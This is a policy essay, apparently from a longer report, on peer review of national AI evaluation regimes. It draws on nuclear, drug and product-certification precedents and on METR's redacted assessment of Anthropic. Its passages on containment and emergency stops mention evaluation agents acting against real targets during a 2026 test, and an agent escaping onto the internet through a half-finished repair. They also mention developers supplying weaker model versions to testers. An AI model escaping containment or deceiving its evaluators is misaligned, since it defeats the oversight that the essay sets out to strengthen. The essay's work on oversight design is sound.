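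The method assumes that the laboratories are competent and honest. A laboratory might skip a difficult test and report that the product passed. If the certifier did not notice, the certifier's file would look orderly, and the visiting experts would probably not notice either. The laboratory also has a commercial reason to please the vendor, which is its customer. Member states rely on licensing and the certifier's supervision to control this. As a further limit, since 2014 they have recognised certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels where they have not agreed common requirements for a type of product.

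Small samples are another weakness. If three of an evaluator's 30 files contain a serious fault, two files picked at random would include a faulty one only 19% of the time. Picking six would raise the chance to 50%, and twelve to 80%. Two files are enough to expose a bad habit that affects every file, but they would probably miss an occasional lapse, and a single lapse could let a dangerous model through.

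An AI review could copy the division between records and underlying evidence. For each evaluation, the reviewers would read records showing when the model arrived, which version of the protocol the staff used, what colleagues said about the draft and how the conclusion changed as a result. They could skip the prompts and the model's answers.

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests, so it is both laboratory and certifier. Its records are its own account of its work, and no separate certifier checks them before reviewers see them. In the EU, much of the evidence comes from developers, so the AI Office is closer to a certifier, but the laboratory may be the vendor itself. In both cases, reviewers would occasionally need to check more than the records. They could watch a test in progress, as FDA staff watched European auditors at work, or ask someone both sides trust to re-examine a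 few dangerous items.

### The legal route to trade secrets

Medicines regulators exchange complete inspection reports rather than sanitised copies. This required a 2012 act of Congress, which allows the FDA to give foreign governments certain trade secrets about drug factories without first getting the company's written consent. The FDA must certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect the information, and must then obtain its written commitment to do so.

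The two halves of that test, authority and ability, differ in much the same way as technical compliance and effectiveness. A government might have the authority to protect trade secrets because its freedom-of-information law exempts them, but lack the ability because its officials leak. The FDA has certified the national governments of all EU countries and has written agreements with all their authorities for human medicines.

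European and US drug regulators expanded their information sharing in stages. According to EMA, confidentiality arrangements have allowed the two sides to exchange unredacted commercial information since 2003, and each has routinely posted liaison officials at the other's premises since 2009. They could share full inspection reports containing trade secrets only after signing a further pair of commitments on 23 August 2017. Ten weeks later, the FDA recognised its first group of European authorities. By then, the regulators had handled each other's less sensitive secrets for fourteen years, which gave them some basis for judging "demonstrated ability".

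A similar law for AI could let a national evaluator show developers' information to certified foreign reviewers. Without one, the evaluator would presumably have to ask each company for permission, and a company could avoid an awkward review by refusing.

The FDA can inspect a drug maker's factory without the company's goodwill, but the UK institute needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. If Parliament allowed it to pass developers' secrets to foreign reviewers without consent, some might stop showing it those models. A state in that position would do better to write peer evaluation into its access agreements from the start, with a list of what reviewers may see. The EU faces less of this risk because it can demand information by law.

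The American law would also be a poor model for dangerous test sets. It covers trade secrets, for which a promise of confidentiality and a good record are reasonable protection. Keeping commercial secrets for decades does not show that a government can safely hold instructions for a biological weapon.

### Nuclear security reviews, where the report stays secret

Since the mid-1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent teams of foreign experts to states that ask for advice on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The experts compare the state's laws and practice with international guidance, and often visit nuclear sites. Their report is confidential by default because it may describe how an intruder could get in. By contrast, the IAEA's reports on nuclear safety regulators become public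 after 90 days unless the state objects.

The public usually gets a press release that names the country, the dates and the kinds of site the team visited, with general remarks about strengths and room for improvement. Some governments have published edited versions of their reports. The IAEA also collects good practices from the missions and shares them with officials in other states, who can learn from a solution without reading about the weakness it addressed.

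This arrangement works well for the host. Its officials can show the team a broken fence or an untrained guard without making it public, and a follow-up mission can check the repair. A foreign government learns much less. It knows that the state invited experts and let them in, which has some value, but a state with poor security could issue almost the same press release as one with excellent security. Since the two are nearly equally likely to "pass", Bayes' theorem implies that the announcement should hardly change anyone's estimate of the state's security.

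The IAEA designed IPPAS to help states improve, so its failure to persuade their neighbours is not a fault. Peer evaluation of an AI regime has to help the state improve and also persuade other states. It could handle the evaluator's weaknesses as IPPAS does, with the details in a confidential annex, as long as the public report still gives a verdict on containment. An ally would learn a good deal from a statement such as "The team found serious faults in containment and confirmed in March that the evaluator had fixed them", while an intruder would learn very little.

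### The Canadian case for selective disclosure

Canada's institute recommends an approach between full publication and an IPPAS-style press release. ISED treats transparency as the default and distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result, without details that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and networks of evaluators, can get more under appropriate controls. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to repair it.

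It also suggests what to publish in place of the withheld material. An evaluator that cannot release a biological test set can explain how its staff built and validated the questions, describe the set in general terms and perhaps add some synthetic examples. It can describe attacks on safeguards at a high level, after checking what a clever reader could infer from the description. It should hold back a large part of any test set to stop developers from training on the answers, though ISED admits evaluators still disagree about how much.

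These substitutes are useful because a reviewer can judge a good deal from how an evaluator validated its questions. The reviewer can ask whether outside biologists checked the questions and how often those biologists disagreed. An evaluator that did this validation can answer without revealing any of the questions.

The Canadian advice, however, concerns what evaluators should report about a model, and it leaves them to decide what is sensitive. That is reasonable when evaluators have no stake in the decision, but under peer evaluation they do, because the details they withhold may show their own mistakes. ISED lists members of the international network among those who could receive details of successful attacks, which would cover reviewers from Canada or Japan. Its advice is less helpful for deciding what to show reviewers from countries outside the network, such as China.

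### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A review published in November 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn through selective disclosure. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data and documents to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

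METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got these conclusions without most of the support for them. Anthropic explained that it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

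METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, which they would not if Anthropic had approved a shorter text without this disclosure.

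METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In a public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

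The public sentence was arguably accurate, but a reader who saw only that would have thought Anthropic was further from its early warning threshold than it was, and more certain about that distance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A peer review team could do the same for a state by comparing a national evaluator's public summary with its internal report.

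A report can leave out important evidence without any visible redactions. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, the company had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence. METR (2026) had gone further in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and publicly discussing the redactions. Reviewers of a state should have the right to comment on omissions as well as redactions.

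### What a reader can still infer

The November assessment gives an outsider reason to believe that competent people saw the evidence and reached the conclusion that METR reports. The conclusion is more credible because parts of it were inconvenient for Anthropic. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would not have told the public that an early warning threshold might already have been crossed.

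An outsider cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This matters more than usual here because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Another team might have read the same files and estimated a smaller acceleration. Redaction does less harm when the missing evidence is unambiguous, such as a log of when a test stopped, since honest reviewers would agree on its meaning. AI peer reviewers should therefore try to use secret material for narrow factual questions and base their broader judgements on evidence that others can read.

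A second reviewer would also help but is hard to arrange. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, described the omitted information as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

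Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee with a duty of scrutiny, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He was right to distinguish the two. The risk that competitors will read something is a reason not to publish it, but it justifies keeping it from a particular reader only if that reader is likely to leak it. In its first letter, Anthropic did not argue that the committee would leak the material.

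The exchange is also a warning to governments that plan to invite reviewers. Britain has a national evaluator that works closely with Anthropic, yet a committee of its Parliament could not get the full text of a report on the company by asking for it. British officials could not safely promise foreign reviewers a developer's material until the developer agreed or the law changed.

### Why states withhold information, and when they stop

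Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a government that has intelligence about another state's secret nuclear work. The government would like to tell an international body, since exposure might bring pressure to stop the work, but it keeps quiet because the details could reveal a satellite's abilities or an informant's identity. More transparency, the usual remedy for mistrust, makes this worse, because the government won't share intelligence with a body if all of it will become public.

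Carnegie and Carson's solution is to equip an international body to keep secrets. The body can then receive intelligence, check it against other evidence and act on the result without publishing the source. They tested the idea on the IAEA, which began using more intelligence from member states in the early 1990s, after its inspectors had missed much of Iraq's weapons programme. They collected data on disclosures to the agency and on suspected nuclear facilities. As the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected facilities fell.

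The confidentiality system may not deserve all the credit, because the Cold War ended at about the same time and the shock of Iraq changed attitudes as well as procedures. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by the same two authors, found support for the argument in other fields, including trade and investment disputes, where the secrets are commercial. Those cases are closer to a developer's worries about revealing its training methods.

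The research fits AI peer evaluation only in part. A state that hands over intelligence about a rival wants the body receiving it to act on it, and fears only for its source. A state under review hands over evidence about itself, so even if a good confidentiality system removes its fear of a leak, it still won't want a bad assessment. Better protection should therefore help reviewers obtain test sets and commercial material, but it will do less to help them obtain evidence of the evaluator's failures. To get that evidence, reviewers need the right to choose which files they see, backed by a penalty for refusal.

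Carnegie and Carson also warn that secrecy gives well-informed states quiet influence, because they choose what the body sees. The United States and Britain, which have the most experienced evaluators, would have the same advantage in AI. They could show impressive secret work to a few reviewers and ask everyone else to take their word for it, while a smaller state with little secret material would have to rely on its public record.

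### Three tiers of access

A workable arrangement can combine these precedents in three tiers. Anyone may read the first. The whole team sees the second, which consists mainly of the evaluator's records, as under Common Criteria. The third contains dangerous knowledge and current weaknesses, and one or two reviewers examine samples of it on the evaluator's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar arrangement for company audits, in which part of the team could view certain information on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. It also suggests that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That might help in the third tier, provided the assessed state does not choose both the system and its instructions.

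| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains | Protection | What the public report can include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Laws and the main terms of access agreements; budget and staffing; protocols without dangerous items; error rates; dates of findings and releases | None needed | All of it |
| Team | Every reviewer | Evaluation files chosen by the reviewers, in sanitised copies; interviews; records of elicitation effort; drill results; reports on closed incidents | Non-disclosure agreements; a reading room; developers' consent or a law that replaces it | Findings and totals that do not identify a product or person |
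| Restricted | One or two reviewers with security clearance | Samples of dangerous questions, elicitation prompts, unpatched flaws and current gaps in containment | Viewing on site; no copies; a security check of notes before they leave | Answers to questions agreed beforehand, and the number of items examined |

Model weights and raw intelligence stay outside all three tiers. Reviewers can check from logs that the evaluator had the weights, and they can ask whether the intelligence reached the test designers without reading it themselves. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware may eventually let reviewers confirm some results they are not allowed to see.

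The agreed questions make the third tier useful. A reviewer might draw 20 items at random from a biological test set of 400 and report how many had a correct answer key and how many were easy to find with a search engine. The other reviewers would learn whether the test was sound without seeing its biological content. If all 20 items were sound, they could be fairly confident, by the same rule of three used earlier, that no more than about 15% of the set was faulty.

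Reviewers also need protection, because a team that has visited several national evaluators is an attractive target. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Third-tier material that never leaves the building cannot be stolen from a reviewer's laptop, though the reviewer will remember some of it.

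The assessed state will want a say in who enters the third tier, since it has to grant the clearance. If it can reject people without limit, it will end up choosing its own examiner. The other states could instead nominate six candidates and let it reject up to four. It might well reject a rival's nominee, and the rival would then have to decide whether it trusts the remaining candidates.

The state should also be able to refuse a particular request, but not to hide the refusal. Reviewers would have the right that METR negotiated, and would publish the kind of material withheld, the reason given and whether a finding depended on it. If they cannot judge a criterion without that material, they should mark it "not demonstrated" and leave it out of any claim that the regime passed, so that regimes with more to hide do not benefit from classifying their files.

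## Carrying out the review, from self-assessment to published report

The access rules determine what reviewers may look at, but what they learn also depends on who they are, whom they talk to and which files they open. Nuclear regulators have been doing this kind of review the longest. Since 2006 the IAEA has run the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in which regulators from several countries examine how another country regulates nuclear and radiation safety. They assess the regulator, not the power stations. The IAEA expected to reach 150 missions by the end of 2024, according to its *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*.

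The nuclear timings below come from the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018). The right-hand column is a suggestion for AI that no state has tried.

| Step | Nuclear review | Possible AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Government asks for a review | 2–3 years before the visit | 6 months before |
| Self-assessment | 9 months or longer | 2 months |
| Preparatory meeting | 6–9 months before the visit | 3 months before |
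| Documents reach the reviewers | At least 2 months before | 1 month before |
| Visit | 9–15 days | 10–12 days |
| Final report | Within 2 months of the state's comments | Within 1 month |
| Publication | After 90 days, unless the state objects | Verdicts at once, details after 90 days |
| Follow-up visit | 2–4 years later | 6–12 months later |
| Next full review | After 10 years | After 2 years, or earlier if something triggers it |

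The nuclear timetable suits power stations that run for decades, but a national AI evaluator that waited two or three years for its review visit would by then be testing different models with different methods.

### The invitation and the self-assessment

A nuclear review starts with a formal request from the government. The IAEA can suggest a mission but cannot impose one, although EU members have a duty to host one every ten years. Voluntary reviews get cooperative hosts, and governments would probably accept no other kind for AI at first. But states with the worst regimes can avoid review by never requesting one, and others can wait until their regimes look good. Joining an AI scheme could be voluntary, with members then required to follow a fixed schedule, which would at least stop them from choosing when to be reviewed.

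The government should request the review, not the national evaluator, because the review has to cover other bodies too. A full IRRS mission covers every agency with a regulatory role, and the IAEA offers a "limited scope" mission to states that want to leave some out. A review of Britain that covered only the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would miss the ministers who decide what to do about its findings. A full review of the United States would have to include whoever runs the classified benchmarking. The US government might well refuse that, and the report's title should then include the words "limited scope".

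The state then assesses itself by answering the IAEA's questions on each requirement, analysing its answers and planning how to fix the weaknesses. The questions cover both whether a rule exists and whether anyone uses it. For an AI regime, "Who has the authority to stop a test?" would be paired with "How long did it take to stop one in the last drill?" The visiting team mostly verifies these answers, so fewer than two dozen people can cover a national system in two weeks.

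The self-assessment accounts for most of the host's costs. IMPEL (2016), a network of European environmental regulators that runs its own peer reviews, warns prospective hosts that staff time is their largest cost. The IAEA has cut the number of questions it asks by 75% to reduce the burden. An AI institute would have to take people off testing to write the answers, and some answers would soon be out of date. AISI changed its test environment within about nine weeks of the July 2026 incident, so a description written that June would have been wrong by October. A short questionnaire on the nine criteria would work better than a long one, with the evaluator correcting its answers on the day the reviewers arrive.

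A state also needs a reason to admit its faults, because otherwise its officials do best to keep quiet and hope the reviewers miss them. If the reviewers recommend something already in the state's own plan, the IAEA acknowledges this in the report. Reviewers of AI regimes could go further and record a separate finding when officials knew about a serious fault and left it out of the self-assessment.

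### Settling the terms

At the preparatory meeting, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator spend about two days with the host. They agree on the scope, dates, documents and places to visit, and record these in written terms of reference. If the state's documents are too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the visit, but only as a last resort.

For AI, this meeting would also have to settle the tiers of access and get the developers' consent. Reviewers would have difficulty deciding how much to name in advance, because listing the files they want gives the evaluator three months to tidy them, while listing nothing may leave reviewers waiting for a company's lawyers for half the visit. They could instead name a class of material, such as every evaluation finished in the past year, have the state clear all of it, and pick individual files after they arrive.

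The IAEA asks each nuclear reviewer to read the documents and send in first impressions at least two weeks before the visit, so that the team leader can still change the programme. AI reviewers should do the same, since it takes little effort. For example, a reviewer who notices that the elicitation protocol is eighteen months old can then ask for an extra afternoon with the people who use it.

### Choosing the reviewers

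The IAEA picks the team in consultation with the host and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. A senior regulator leads the team, and nobody from the host country may serve on it. Teams usually have 12 to 21 experts, and ideally at least half the reviewers have taken part in a mission before, either as reviewers or as hosts.

A host that picked its own examiners would pick friendly ones, but it might fear spies or people with a grudge if other governments picked them. A neutral secretariat avoids both problems, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The International Network is the obvious candidate, but Britain coordinates it in 2026 and could hardly choose the people who examine AISI. The members could instead keep a common list of qualified reviewers and draw names by lot, allowing the host a small number of objections.

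The list of available reviewers would be short. If each of the network's ten founding members could spare three people, the other nine would supply 27 for any one member's review, and a team of ten would use more than a third of them. Ten is probably enough, and a smaller team means fewer people who might leak. The team would need people who have done elicitation themselves, a statistician, a security engineer, and someone who has worked in a ministry and knows how officials ignore advice.

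Experts from rival countries can serve on the same review team, at least in nuclear safety. China's latest mission, in 2025, included experts from the United States and Britain and an observer from Japan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Mark Foy, formerly Britain's chief nuclear inspector, led the mission. The team had 24 people and the visit lasted 12 days (EnergyMarketPrice, 2025). This kind of cooperation is harder in AI, because a reviewer could take home elicitation methods of commercial or military value. A rival country might be limited to sending an observer, who could watch how the team worked without entering the restricted tier.

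Former employees of developers are another awkward group. AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, so a ban would exclude some of the best evaluators. They also know how a company can mislead testers, for instance by supplying a version of the model that performs worse than the one on sale. But they may own shares in their old employer, hope to return to it, or have signed confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling the team what they know.

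A ban on former developer staff would do more harm than good. They could serve if they held no shares in or job offers from any developer, had left at least two years earlier, and kept away from files on their old employer's models. They should also agree not to join a developer for a year afterwards, since they would leave the review knowing how an evaluator catches companies out. The share rule matters most, because a reviewer with a large holding in one company gains if the team is lenient with an evaluator that has been lenient with that company. Research on biased reviewers also supports strict rules.

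### Interviews, and talking to developers alone

The IAEA's reviewers draw on documents, interviews and direct observation. The team leader tells the host on the first day that the mission is neither an inspection nor an audit, and reviewers conduct interviews as an exchange between colleagues. This encourages people to talk, and an AI team should take the same tone. But it also has to convince governments that were not present, so it should ask for a record to support every important answer. For example, if a manager explains that staff can challenge a draft conclusion, the team should ask to see the last draft that somebody challenged.

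Nuclear reviewers also visit power stations and other licensed sites, where they watch the national inspectors at work and talk to the licensee, the organisation that holds the permit. The IAEA prefers the regulator to stay out of these conversations so that the licensee can speak frankly.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. But in Britain the developer also has power over the evaluator, AISI, because it can stop sharing its unreleased models. AISI's staff might hesitate to complain about a company in front of its representatives, so reviewers should also meet the staff alone.

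The evaluator would have fair reasons to want to attend. In a private meeting, a developer that disliked a critical finding could disparage the people who made it, and the evaluator could not answer. The team can address this by putting any disputed claim to the evaluator afterwards, without necessarily naming the company. The evaluator might also worry that the reviewers would accidentally reveal how it tests. To prevent this, the team can ask questions without volunteering information.

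Most of the questions should be factual, such as when the company handed over the model, whether the safeguards were off, what the evaluator reported, and what the company changed as a result. Reviewers can compare the answers with the evaluator's records. They should be more careful with opinions, since a company may find its evaluator pleasant to work with because the evaluator is undemanding.

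### Whether to watch a live evaluation

Nuclear reviewers watch real inspections. According to the IAEA, when it had its own internal radiation safety regulator reviewed in 2024, the team followed inspectors around an insect pest control laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Reviewers who watch an inspection see how staff apply a procedure when something unexpected happens, which a file written afterwards may not show.

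A live test of an unreleased model would be the nearest equivalent, but it has drawbacks. The reviewers would see an unannounced product. The test may last longer than their visit, or there may be no test that fortnight. Staff who know foreigners are watching will follow the protocol more closely than usual. Replaying the logs of an old test avoids these problems, but the logs leave out what staff said to each other when a score looked wrong.

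Testing a released model would avoid most of the commercial secrecy. The reviewers could choose one of the evaluator's standard tests that morning, watch staff set it up and run part of it, and call for an emergency stop without warning. They would see whether the tools worked, who had the authority to stop the run and how long stopping it took. They could also sit in on a real meeting about a draft conclusion, with the product's name removed. None of this would show how staff cope under pressure before a major release, so the team would still need the files from one such release.

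The IAEA schedules site visits no later than the fourth day, so that reviewers can use what they observe to guide the rest of the mission. An AI review team should hold its live session equally early, so that if an emergency stop takes forty minutes, for example, the reviewers have the remaining days to find out why.

Each evening the nuclear team meets for about an hour to compare observations and agree on what to pursue the next day. The host's liaison officer normally attends, which helps clear up misunderstandings quickly, but the host also learns what the team doubts and where it will look next. AI reviewers could invite the liaison officer for the first half of the meeting and then continue alone.

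### Which files to open

Suppose an evaluator completed 40 evaluations last year and four of the files are defective. In one, a broken tool may have lowered the model's score without anyone noticing. The reviewers do not know how many files are defective or which ones.

If four of 40 files are defective and the reviewers draw two at random, the chance that the first is sound is 36/40, and the chance that the second is then also sound is 35/39. The chance that both are sound is the product, 81%, so the reviewers find at least one defective file only 19% of the time. If they draw ten, the chance that all are sound is the product of ten such fractions, ending with 27/31, or 30%, so they find at least one defective file 70% of the time.

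| Files read | Chance of finding a defect | The same, if the state first removes two of the defective files | Belief that the regime is sound after a clean random draw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 43% | 25% | 64% |
| 10 | 70% | 46% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 78% | 95% |

The last column applies Bayes' theorem to two possible regimes, a sound one with no defective files and a weak one with four.

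If the assessed state chooses the files and knows which are defective, the reviewers have no chance of finding a defect, whether they read two files or 36. Other governments then learn nothing from a clean result. This can happen without dishonesty, because officials who are proud of their work will naturally offer their best files.

Letting the state and the reviewers each choose half the files doesn't help much. If the state picks five files without defects and the reviewers draw five at random from the other 35, they find a defect 48% of the time, against 70% if they had drawn all ten. Letting the state withhold a few files is nearly as damaging, as the third column shows. A state that may classify four files can remove every defective one. Reviewers should therefore make the draw before they hear which files the state considers too sensitive, and publish how many of the drawn files the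 state then withheld.

The draw also depends on a complete list. An evaluator could leave an embarrassing test off the list, and random selection would not reveal the omission. To check for gaps, reviewers can compare the list with the dates of public model releases and with what developers tell them in private about the models they gave the evaluator.

These percentages assume that a reviewer who opens a defective file recognises the defect. If reviewers recognise only half of the defective files they open, ten files give a 42% chance of finding a problem. How carefully reviewers read therefore matters about as much as the number of files they read, and careful reading takes time. A pair of Common Criteria experts may cover only two files in a five-day visit. At that pace, ten experts would need a working week to read ten files, which is feasible in a visit of 10–12 days.

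A purely random draw could still miss the most important evaluation. The team might draw seven files at random and choose three more because they preceded an important release or because the evaluator's first and final conclusions differed. It should report the two groups separately, because only the random files are evidence of the evaluator's ordinary work. A defect among the chosen three may just mean that the reviewers guessed correctly where to find one.

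### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

IRRS reviewers can make three kinds of finding. They must make a recommendation whenever the state does not meet an IAEA safety requirement because an arrangement is missing, incomplete or badly implemented. Each recommendation must name the requirement and the body responsible. Reviewers make a suggestion when the state could do better but has not clearly fallen short of a requirement. They record a good practice when work is so much better than what they generally see elsewhere that other regulators should consider copying it.

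Reviewers write that the regulator "should" do something in a recommendation, and that it "should consider" doing it in a suggestion. Suppose the AI standard requires someone to be able to stop any test at any time. If nobody is on duty at night while agents are running, the reviewers would recommend that the evaluator put someone on duty. If a person is there but has to telephone a manager in another building, they might suggest a simpler procedure. If an evaluator publishes a frank account of its own incident within a week, as AISI did, they might record that as a good practice.

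The categories also protect both sides. Without a fixed rule, a polite team could describe a serious failure as an idea worth considering, and a zealous one could treat its own country's practices as requirements. Because each recommendation has to cite the standard, the host can see whether the reviewers have gone beyond it.

The IAEA does not outright prohibit ranking states by their number of findings, but it wants it clearly noted that the numbers don't measure one regulator's performance against another's. The American mission of 2010 produced 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that Britain's 2019 mission produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions, but the higher number of recommendations doesn't show that British regulation was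 worse.

The number of findings in a review is a poor basis for ranking countries. Two teams may split the same problem into different numbers of findings, and the IAEA encourages reviewers to merge findings that recur across topics. A review with a wider scope will also tend to find more. A count gives a recommendation about a missing law the same weight as one about a missing manual. A host that expected to be ranked would also contest more findings and admit less in its self-assessment.

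Allies will still want to compare regimes. AI reviewers can help them by giving a verdict on each of the nine criteria, including "not demonstrated" where the state withheld the evidence. Japan, for example, could then see that an evaluator is strong on elicitation and weak on containment, which is more useful for deciding whether to share a model than knowing that the evaluator received eleven recommendations.

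### Correcting facts without negotiating findings

IRRS reviewers write their report during the visit. On the model schedule, they give the host a draft on the second Tuesday and get written comments by midday on Wednesday. They revise the text, hold a further discussion on Thursday if the host needs one, and present their main findings at an exit meeting on Friday. After the team has gone home, the host can still send comments on factual accuracy, but it cannot reopen the recommendations and suggestions.

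The host should correct factual errors in the draft report but not change its judgements. It knows its own system better than any visitor, so it will catch mistakes such as a misread date or two committees confused with each other. If it could also edit the judgements, it would soften the embarrassing ones, and other governments could not tell how much. For example, if a draft says an evaluator took three hours to stop a dangerous test and the log shows one hour, the evaluator should get that corrected. If the draft concludes that an hour was too long, the evaluator can publish its disagreement but cannot delete the conclusion.

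Correcting a fact can sometimes affect a finding. If a correction removes the only ground for a recommendation, the recommendation ought to be dropped. The review team should make that decision and record why.

The host has more influence earlier in the process. Reviewers share provisional findings with their counterparts as soon as they can, and the team leader has to make sure that recommendations to the government are realistic. Both practices make the state more likely to act, but they also give officials several days to argue that a recommendation is unrealistic before the wording is final. An AI secretariat could keep a copy of the first full draft so that a later inquiry could establish which findings were weakened and at whose request.

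An AI report needs a second check, for sensitive details, that most nuclear safety reports do not need. The state and the affected developers would carry it out and could ask the team to remove such details, but they should have to identify the exact words and explain the harm in publishing them. The team would keep its verdict and mark where text was removed, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic. Ten working days would be enough, because a longer period would give lawyers time to contest the verdict as well.

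### The 90-day rule

At first only the host, the team and the relevant IAEA staff receive the final report. For 90 days the host decides who else may see it, and the IAEA encourages the host to publish it. If the host hasn't published the report by then, the IAEA makes it public, unless the host has specifically asked to keep it restricted.

The state can therefore still keep the report secret, but somebody must sign that decision and may later have to explain it. If publication required a signed decision instead, a busy or embarrassed ministry could leave the report unpublished by doing nothing.

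Publishing reports by default seems to work. The IAEA doesn't appear to publish a count of the states that release their reports, but its *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* marks the missions whose reports anyone can download. In a sample of 19 IRRS missions and follow-ups between January 2016 and early 2025, each to a different state, 18 had a public report, including those to Belarus, Cameroon, India and Japan. The exception was Ghana, whose mission ended in December 2024 and had no report on the calendar as of August 2025. The same calendar pages list seven nuclear security missions, whose reports are confidential by default, and none has a public report there.

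The rule cannot explain all of this difference, since security reports contain more that would help an intruder. The sample also covers only 19 missions, a fraction of the total. Still, few governments in the sample used their right to object, even though some had little tradition of openness.

Full publication matters because the headline findings are so alike and can leave out important recommendations. *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports a mission's finding that Jordan has a "well-established regulatory framework". The 2024 team also found the IAEA's own internal regulator well established, but it told the IAEA to review whether that regulator had enough people and money, and to consider formalising its independence.

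An AI scheme could make publication compulsory, keep the IAEA's default or leave everything to the host. Compulsory publication would give allies the most information, but it might deter the states they most want to examine, or lead reviewers to tone down their findings. A split rule seems best. Every member state would agree beforehand to immediate publication of the nine verdicts, including any "not demonstrated". The detailed text would follow after 90 days unless the state objected, and the secretariat would announce any objection. The delay would give the evaluator time to repair weaknesses before outsiders read about them.

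### When to come back

A nuclear follow-up mission normally takes place two to four years after the first. The reviewers go through the old findings one by one and either close each one or leave it open. They can also close a finding before the work is finished, based on the progress so far and their confidence that the state will complete it. Britain's follow-up needed only seven days and seven experts to check all 43 recommendations and suggestions, so repeat visits can take fairly little time and staff.

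AI reviewers should be wary of closing a finding because they are confident that the fix will be finished. That is reasonable for a half-complete training programme, but it would be reckless for containment, where a half-finished repair can still let an agent escape onto the internet.

The full nuclear review cycle lasts about ten years, and even that industry can change a lot in that time. China had 32 reactors in operation at its follow-up review in 2016 and 59 at its next mission nine years later. For AI, even the four-year limit on follow-ups would be far too long. Whole generations of models would be released and replaced between visits, and people would still be reassured by a good verdict long after the methods behind it had changed.

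More frequent full reviews are only part of the answer, because they would exhaust the small pool of reviewers and the host's staff. Participants in the IAEA's 2023 workshop called for later missions to concentrate on fewer topics, chosen by looking for gaps. An AI scheme could combine a full review every two years with narrow early reviews when particular events occur:

- A test causes harm, or nearly causes harm, outside the evaluator's own systems.
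- The evaluator loses access to a major developer's unreleased models for more than two weeks.
- Users or researchers discover a dangerous ability that the evaluator tested for and missed.
- More than a third of the technical staff leave within a year.
- The evaluator starts to test a new kind of system, or the government changes its legal powers.

Two of these would have applied to Britain in 2026, when AISI's agents acted against real targets in July and American developers withheld new models for 17 days in September. Neither event would have justified repeating the whole review. Three reviewers could have spent a few days on containment after the July incident, and British officials could have answered written questions about access after the September one.

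The assessed state should not decide whether a trigger has occurred, since it has the most to lose. The secretariat could decide, or any three participating states could demand a review. Rivals might use that power to harass an evaluator, so each early review should stay within the topic that prompted it, and the same event should not justify a second one.

Some events point to a weakness that many evaluators share. AISI described its open internet access as common practice, so a review of AISI alone would have left the other evaluators unexamined. European nuclear regulators handle shared weaknesses by reviewing one topic in many countries at once. *Topical peer reviews*, from the regulators' group ENSREG, describes how outsiders can send written questions to each country about its national report. The first review covered ageing reactors in 19 countries. The second, on fire protection,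 ran from 2021 to 2025 and ended with 22 country reports, according to ENSREG. An AI version would have to take about three months, which is possible if the reviewers rely on written reports and questions and visit only the evaluators whose answers worry them.

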